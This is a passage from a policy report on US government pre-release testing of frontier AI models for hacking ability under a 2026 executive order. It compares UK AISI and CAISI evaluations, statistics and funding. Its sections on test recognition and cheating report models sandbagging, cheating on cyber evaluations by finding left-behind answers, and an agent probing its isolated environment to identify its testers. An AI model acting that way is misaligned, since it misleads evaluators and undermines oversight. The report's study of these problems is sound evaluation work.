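| 25 | NSA's director decides that it is | Knows of the model, but has no agreed right to run it |
| 30 | The developer gives access | Can test the model |
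| 60 | The developer releases the model to other trusted partners | Can go on testing if the developer agrees |
| 90 | The developer releases the model to the public | Can test the public version like any customer |

The government depends on the developer's goodwill at every stage before public release. Section 3 does not require the developer to ask on day 15 or provide access on day 30. A developer that does provide access may supply a version with safeguards that block the most useful tests. If the testers find something alarming on day 58, they can ask for more time, but the developer may release the model on day 60 anyway.

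The decision on day 25 is hard to explain from the order's text alone. The order provides for access to models that are already covered, but the NSA needs access to a model to run its benchmark. The developer might give the NSA access before the 30 days begin, or it might send its own scores, which the NSA would have to compare with a threshold set for a different test. CAISI might also already have the model under its separate agreements with developers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people in the industry said in September that they still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

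### Thirty days instead of ninety

An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours before, telling reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer". He argued that companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts.

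The release of Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of the change. Outside partners received the model on 7 April, six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. With a 30-day period, officials could have started testing on 8 March. With a 90-day period, they would have started on 7 January, seven weeks before Anthropic's staff had the model, so either officials would have had to test an unfinished version or Anthropic would have had to postpone the release. Sacks's argument is therefore sound for a company that moves this quickly. Postponing the release would also have made defenders wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their software.

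But thirty days is not long for the testers. OpenAI took 25 days to determine whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, although it was also improving its safeguards during that time. Its staff already knew the model and had the tools to run it. A government team would first have to install the model on secure computers and build a harness for it.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the framework to companies including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, and the White House did not publish it. Most public knowledge of its contents therefore comes from unnamed people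 who saw it at a meeting but could not keep a copy.

These people told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios' *Scoop*). Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the model's parameters. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and one person in the industry summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

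It is also unclear how this definition fits with the classified threshold in the order. A threshold stays the same until somebody changes it, but whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on what other companies have built. A model released in 2027 might hack as well as Mythos Preview did and still not count as state-of-the-art if better models existed by then.

Excluding open-weight models creates a larger gap. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, so testing before release could matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

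The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding them. The chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before, but Mitchell does not report what they discussed. Open-weight models still lag behind closed ones, so for now the exclusion mainly affects abilities that a closed model has already shown. It would matter more if an open-weight developer took the lead.

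Under the framework, the government would reportedly store covered models in high-security environments, let only a limited number of employees use them and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. These security rules should reassure developers worried about theft, but they may make the tests worse if they exclude specialists who know how to get the most out of a model.

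Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will receive, and they do not waste time on flaws that further training would remove. But they start later, when the developer has already announced release dates to its customers and has less time to make changes.

Companies that officials did not invite know even less. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that they may have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. People familiar with the framework told Axios that many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside it. Among those companies,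 the secrecy matters most to any that are nearing the threshold and cannot tell how close they are.

### Participation and completed tests by December 2026

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". This goes further than the order, under which developers may offer the government covered models. DiMolfetta reports that Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from use of a commercial service to testing on classified networks. His remark is good evidence that the NSA wanted broad access in August, but it does not establish what access the agency already had.

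Several companies shared models with the government before the framework was ready. The government worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after imposing the export controls, and then with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models too. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble these reviews. But the classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so the reviews do not show that the NSA had used it on any of these models.

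The most informative evidence comes from a lawsuit. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing, but it supplied an index briefly describing each of the 30 records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the index.

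One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared to receive "a covered model" before release. If the index describes them correctly, the government has approved partners for at least one model it considers covered. The office also wrote that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that a developer proposes some of its customers and the government decides which may have the model early.

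The earliest of these messages is five weeks older than the framework. Officials may have begun approving partners before they finished the rules, or they may have applied the term "covered model" to earlier decisions when they compiled the index. The index names no company or model. On 26 June, a day after the first message, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 institutions, so some of the records may concern that decision. The messages are about who may receive a model, and they don't show whether the NSA tested it beforehand or how thoroughly.

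No public source confirms that the NSA has completed a test with the classified benchmark, and the government has published no list of covered models. Astra is an obvious candidate because OpenAI rated it Critical, but the public does not know whether the NSA's director has designated it. The White House statement on the 3 December meeting with AI companies, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions no results of tests under the order.

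### A result that the developer may never see

Developers usually know more about their models than the government does, but an NSA test can partly reverse this, because the order requires officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The NSA may know how the model performs against realistic secret targets, while the developer may not know the model's score, the threshold or the reason for the decision.

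This could make a release more dangerous. Suppose NSA specialists, using a better harness and more computing power, get a model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network after it failed to do so in the developer's tests. If they keep the result to themselves, the developer will choose safeguards for a weaker model than the one it has. The NSA has a strong reason to warn the developer, since attackers could use the model against American networks. But it also has a reason to stay silent if the warning would reveal a technique it wants to use abroad. President Biden's 2024 memorandum required the AI Safety Institute to tell a developer about a serious danger to public safety, but Section 3 of Trump's order contains no such duty.

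Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark. According to Breaking Defense, he said a company cannot refuse the label even if it declines to join the program.

He is right about models on public sale, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. A developer can make an unreleased model much harder to label by refusing access to it. Section 3 also attaches no duty to the label. But a bank might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA has classed as a powerful hacking tool, and an official who wants new export controls might cite the designation. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary arrangements with many participants may become standards that companies cannot easily ignore. The firm also says the criteria will not go through the public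 consultation that usually precedes a federal standard. Foreign developers also worry about handing their models to another country's intelligence agency.

A secret test can also contain mistakes that nobody outside the government can find. Anthropic could find the grading errors in Cybench because it had the tasks and the answers. A developer that suspected a similar mistake in an NSA test would have neither. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related criticism that the same agency sets the standard and applies it with no outside check.

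However, there are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Secrecy keeps the solutions out of training data. Realistic tasks might be based on American government networks or unpatched flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could submit a version that performs just below it. These reasons apply less strongly to a developer's own results, which the NSA could explain to one of the developer's employees with a security clearance without revealing the tasks.

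These arguments are even weaker as reasons for hiding the procedure. Koopman's colleague Neil Chilson told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Knowing how many officials may use a model, or whom a developer should contact, would not help anyone cheat on the test. Defenders of the administration reply that national security is at stake and that the framework is still changing. It is reasonable not to publish every draft, but the companies that are supposed to follow the framework need to know which version is current.

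The government has not been clear about whether the framework is classified. In August a White House official defended the decision not to publish it by saying that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified national security information. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework after August, or the August remark may have been imprecise. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the government and Protect Democracy.

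### Gaps in the order

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, listed gaps in the order on 9 July, three weeks before the framework was due. The order did not define a covered frontier model, relied on agencies' existing money, and did not make clear which agency should do the technical work of building a benchmark. The service warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

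The August framework reduces the last of these problems if agencies follow the reported rules on storage and logs. The exclusion of open-weight models, however, is a clear case of narrow criteria. The NSA may have closed the gap in the definition by setting a classified threshold, but the public and most companies cannot tell. Developers also have reasons to decline to take part. The service noted that participants may face more searching questions about how they built and trained their models, although they may also get closer help with security from defence and civilian agencies.

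It is unclear whether the process covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer may ask the government about any model "under development", which could include one it never intends to sell. But the period of access is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and a model with no planned release has no such date. The advice to share models close to public release also suggests that the process is not meant for internal models.

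The incident practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published in October apply to "high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask developers to report what went wrong, but not to hand over the model. If a company used an unannounced model for its own research for a year and noticed no incident, neither the order nor the October practices would require it to tell the NSA that the model existed.

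## How well can government testers measure a model?

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the best public evidence on how well a government can measure hacking ability comes from UK AISI, which publishes its methods and many of its scores. Its testers can tell when one model is far better than another at the same task, but they have much more trouble estimating how often either model would break into a network that people are defending.

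### Single tasks and time horizons

UK AISI's simplest tests are narrow, self-contained tasks, including capture-the-flag exercises. They cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). UK AISI sorts the tasks into four difficulty levels. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate at the expert level, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

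A success rate like this is hard to interpret, because it would rise if the testers added easier tasks. UK AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. The testers assign each task the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then run the model on all the tasks and calculate its time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and a model may fail at some things that a person does quickly.

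Time horizons are most useful for following a trend. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Time horizons would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

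Lyptus Research, a private research firm, ran its own tests with ten security professionals and found that models' time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The British trend is therefore unlikely to be due to the tasks UK AISI chose. The two sets of horizons are not directly comparable, though, because Lyptus reported the task length at which models succeed half the time, which is longer than the same model's horizon at 80% success.

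### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine separate tasks into an attack, which a good score on the individual tasks does not establish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted a route for it to find. Testers record how many steps the model completes, so they learn something even from a failed run.

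In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

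Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in which three separate systems manage the Windows accounts for corporate staff, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no password for any Windows account. Without a planted route to follow, it must obtain the hash of the research administrator's password, a scrambled form that an intruder can often use in place of the password.

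On 1 December UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol had not solved the range in any completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With the range already built, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days before its release, from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

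A mistake in the range's router made the task easier than UK AISI had planned. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they reached protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside such a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in. UK AISI will test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

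The result also bears on the company's September claim that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, which outsiders could not confirm from the company's own evidence. After an independent check three months later, UK AISI's researchers said their findings supported the claim for both models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Zero Energy closely matches OpenAI's condition about attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

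### What ten runs can establish

A model may succeed in one run and fail in the next because it makes different choices each time. Testers estimate its true success rate from a small number of runs. The table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each result, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
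| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of 10 runs, and the first did so in three of 10. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap between 26% and 65%, so both checkpoints could have the same true success rate. If they did, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

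Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint really was better. It also completed UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that range before. But there were too few runs on The Last Ones to establish that the later checkpoint was better. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

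Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics consider GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and the later Mythos checkpoint six times, which neither confirms nor refutes the sceptics' view. UK AISI initially counted only two successes for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. In a sample of ten, one run changes the estimated success rate by ten percentage points.

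The difference on Zero Energy is much too large to be due to chance. Even if UK AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only five runs, the highest plausible success rate after five failures would be 52%, well below the lowest plausible rate for either Astra model. After ten failures in ten runs, it would be 31%. A few runs are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but most decisions about the next model will involve smaller differences, which take more runs to detect.

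More runs would make the estimates more precise, and they need not be expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost about $18,000. UK AISI has also released a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough. But the intervals in the table allow only for chance. The router mistake affected all the Zero Energy runs, so another hundred runs on the same range would have narrowed the interval without correcting the starting position.

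### Five attempts instead of one

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Testers could therefore report a score of 30% or 83% for the same model, depending on whether they measure the success rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in five.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, uses both kinds of score. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59% on one suite, and on another it solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". An official might mistake the second figure for a 91% success rate. A model with only a 30% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would be expected to solve about 18 of the 22 at least once if it had five attempts at each.

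The 83% is also uncertain because it is calculated from the 30%, which is itself an estimate. If the 30% comes from three successes in ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from about 29% to more than 99%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. This is roughly true on a range, where each run starts with a fresh copy of the network and the model has no record of earlier runs. It is often untrue elsewhere. Suppose a model always gets into three networks in ten, because they have a flaw it can exploit, and never gets into the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but five attempts on one network are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who studies each failure, however, may do better than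 83%.

Failed attempts may also alert a defender. If half of them do, and the defender then shuts the attacker out, the 83% chance of success falls to about 46%. A criminal who will rob any company can avoid much of this problem by trying five different ones, but an intelligence service that needs a particular ministry's files cannot. UK AISI's ranges do not capture this difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that UK AISI, when it published the Mythos Preview results, said the ranges do not penalize a model for setting off security alerts.

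### How a limit of 2.5 million tokens changes the result

UK AISI's time-horizon tests stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that testers can compare new models with older ones under the same conditions. The limit also makes every model look weaker than it is, and applying it to Zero Energy shows roughly how much.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on that range used 73.1 million tokens, or 29 times the limit of 2.5 million. If the model used tokens at a steady rate, the limit would have stopped it after about 32 minutes of a 15.4-hour run. Even the fastest run, which cost about $50, probably used around 22 million tokens. The limit would therefore have changed the score from 12 out of 12 to 0 out of 12, and officials would have concluded that the network was safe from this model. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6, so a test with that limit measures only the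 danger from an attacker who stops after spending that much.

Removing the limit creates a different problem, because the narrow suite is too easy for the best models. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once testers removed the limit. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. Without such tasks, they learn only that its time horizon is longer than their longest task. UK AISI says it cannot calculate time horizons without the limit because success rates are too high.

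The token limit keeps the suite useful for a while longer but changes what it measures. A new model that solves the same tasks with fewer tokens will have a longer time horizon under the limit, even if its predecessor could eventually solve everything it can. UK AISI also finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A fixed low limit therefore understates the newest models' abilities most, and probably makes progress look slower than it is.

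Raising the limit indefinitely is also wasteful, because a stuck model may keep using tokens without making progress. In work with Irregular, UK AISI described choosing a budget as a trade-off between underestimating the model and paying for unproductive tokens. One practical answer is to run one test with a fixed limit, for comparison over time, and another with as much money as a serious attacker would spend.

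### Mistakes in the test, and cheating

Some errors come from the test itself. In another UK AISI exercise, testers ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. Some runs were misconfigured in ways that may have made the task harder, according to DataCentreNews UK. The mistake in Zero Energy's router made that task easier. An outsider with only the scores could not have detected either problem or known whether the scores were too high or too low.

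Models also cheat. In July UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model can score a success without hacking anything if it finds the answer in a file the testers left behind. Testers can catch this by reading the transcript, the record of everything the model did, but a single Zero Energy run produces tens of millions of tokens. UK AISI has built a tool called Transect to help evaluators decide which parts to read closely.

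Neither developers nor governments are clearly better at finding such mistakes. The best protection is to have a second team check the environment and the grading. This is easier when testers publish their methods.

### Too little elicitation

Even a test without mistakes can understate a model's ability if the testers did not draw out its full ability. UK AISI uses a simple harness for its time-horizon tests, and acknowledges that better harnesses and larger budgets would raise the scores. A skilled hacker with the model may also be more dangerous than either alone. UK AISI expects that a person steering GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker.

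The Cyber Weapon Index from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the American military and intelligence agencies, also emphasises the harness. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has an interest in persuading agencies that they need more than a model, so the index is not independent evidence of how dangerous any particular model is. The point about harnesses is sound regardless of the index's ratings, because an agency that tests a bare model learns little about an attacker who has built good software around it.

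Developers can usually reduce this error better than governments can. They know how they trained the model, which prompts suit it and where it tends to stop before finishing a task, and they can train it further on hacking tasks to see how much it improves. They also have access to it for longer. But these advantages help only if the developer tries to get a high score, and outside testers may be more persistent.

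### Targets unlike real networks

Elicitation cannot correct for a test network that differs from the networks people want to protect. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team watches the network and nothing responds to an intrusion. UK AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well on simulated machines. The software lacked patches issued since September.

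These omissions make the task easier, but others may make it harder. Zero Energy has no real users who might reveal a password and none of the old, forgotten systems that many companies keep running. It also has no cloud services, though most organisations now depend on them. The test could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to attack real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

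GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on the target. It solved Zero Energy every time it finished a run, but failed all of the hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware. On the suite's easier levels, it solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" and 39% of the "Hard". GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on Hard than on Medium, so human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to how well a model will do. Officials who saw only the British result on Zero Energy might think Astra could break into anything or, if they saw only Irregular's hardest challenges, that well-protected systems were safe.

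Governments are better placed than developers to correct this error. Agencies such as the NCSC and CISA know which weaknesses are common in real organisations because they help those organisations after attacks. They can also test a model against their own networks. Developers can buy realistic ranges from a company such as SpecterOps, which designed and built ranges for UK AISI. But developers lack the agencies' knowledge of foreign networks and their defenders.

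### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. It might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers would then underestimate its abilities. It might also attack more freely than it would on a real network, because it believes it cannot harm anyone, and testers could then overestimate its willingness to attack.

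UK AISI has evidence that agents can find out where they are running. In an experiment it described in April, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows it is running on a government testing body's computers can easily guess that it is being tested. The experiment does not show that any model has lowered its cyber score after guessing this, and if the Astra models held back, they did not do so enough to fail Zero Energy.

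Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, is hard to detect from scores alone because a model that lacks the ability also fails. UK AISI has compared ten detection methods. One way to look for sandbagging is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct solutions. If the copy then solves many tasks it had failed, the model probably had the ability already, though the copy may also have learned something new. A developer can do this with any of its models because it holds the parameters, but a government can do it only if the developer gives it that level of access or publishes the parameters. The developer can also check its records for customers who got the model to do things it had failed to do in tests.

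The developer therefore has the advantage in detecting a hidden ability, but a government can make a test hard to recognise by giving the model real work. If the NSA asks a model to look for flaws in one of the agency's own networks, the target is real and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Testing Kimi K3 without permission

Governments do not always need a developer's cooperation to test a model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and the American testing centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They needed no early-access agreement because the model was already public.

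Government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber ability. CAISI (2026) reports that on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

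The single completed run is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench results are stronger evidence that it was behind the leading models. Zero successes in 41 tasks would be very unlikely if it were nearly as good as they are.

Without an agreement, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores drew on more tasks in more areas of hacking, so Kimi K3's overall score will be too low if it is better at moving through a network than at writing exploits. The comparison still relied on American companies, whose models the testers ran with safeguards disabled.

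Once Moonshot published the parameters, testers and attackers could retrain the model and try again, so the July scores are best read as a minimum estimate of its abilities. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

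## Do governments have the staff, money and computers to test?

UK AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test and four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it. A testing body can test a model this quickly only if it can pay specialists to build tests before the models arrive. In the United States, CAISI has little money for this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, that staff had left, and that the centre had no permanent director.

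### CAISI and UK AISI compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | £66 million a year, about $88 million (June 2026) |
| Extra money | $10 million loan over two years (2026) | £120 million (October 2026 budget) |
| Staff | Probably fewer than 70 (July 2026) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) |
| Director | Acting (November 2026) | Interim (June 2026) |
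| Tests completed | More than 40 evaluations (by May 2026) | More than 30 models (by March 2026) |

The Associated Press ratio is about right. UK AISI says its funding is £66 million per financial year, almost nine times CAISI's $10 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain's 2025 Spending Review also set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money is part of a £2 billion AI plan that runs for four years from 2026-27, according to Highways Magazine, so it averages £60 million a year, or eight times CAISI's funding. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a federal technology fund, bringing the centre's 2026 total to about $15 million.

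Each body spends only part of its money on work related to hacking. Both also study other dangers, such as biological weapons, and UK AISI gives grants to outside researchers.

The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI is likely to grow. In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would add £30 million a year if spent over four years, and would almost triple the institute's budget if spent in one. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's funding is $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year.

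In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would provide $20 million a year for CAISI. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs about $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI receives now. FedScoop reports that he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead blame a House rule that capped the funding at $20 million.

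UK AISI had about 200 staff in June, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. Transformer says that this is more than three times CAISI's number, which implies that CAISI has fewer than 70. DSIT (2026), the department that runs UK AISI, says that the institute has tested more than 30 models, while CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, so the totals are not directly comparable. If they were, they would suggest that CAISI uses much less labour per test.

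Transformer also reported that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities in the models that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may be because UK AISI's larger team can search for longer, but CAISI may also have found problems that the companies or the government kept private.

UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers also use. These computers are most useful for testing open-weight models, which a tester can install and retrain. Closed models usually run on the developer's own computers, so a tester needs free access or money for tokens. Tokens cost little by a government's standards. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, a thousand runs on the Zero Energy range would cost about $429,000, or 4% of CAISI's regular funding. Specialists who can build such a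 range are harder to get.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI had a permanent director when last reported, but UK AISI's leadership has been steadier. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, took over as its interim director in September 2025 and shares the leadership with a chief research officer. At CAISI, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director. Running NIST, a much larger organisation, leaves less time to negotiate access with developers or to get other officials to listen to CAISI's findings.

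### Pay and security clearance

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology official, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably return to industry.

UK AISI pays its cyber specialists above the usual civil service scale for technical staff. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber team, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary combines £76,475 in basic pay with a £68,525 technical allowance. The institute advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior specialist may earn more than the director. But the institute cannot offer shares, as a developer such as Anthropic can.

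The institute may hire people of any nationality, and new staff need only a criminal record check and a baseline security check before they start. It strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. These rules let it choose from more people and hire them sooner, but these checks are lighter than the one Britain requires for regular work with secret material. Some of its testers may therefore understand a model well but not be cleared to read an intelligence report about how a foreign service uses it.

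In the United States, about 250 prospective recruits to CISA were waiting for clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In November, the White House gave a smaller number for recruits who had already joined. The longer prospective recruits wait, the more likely they are to take another job.

### The cuts at CISA

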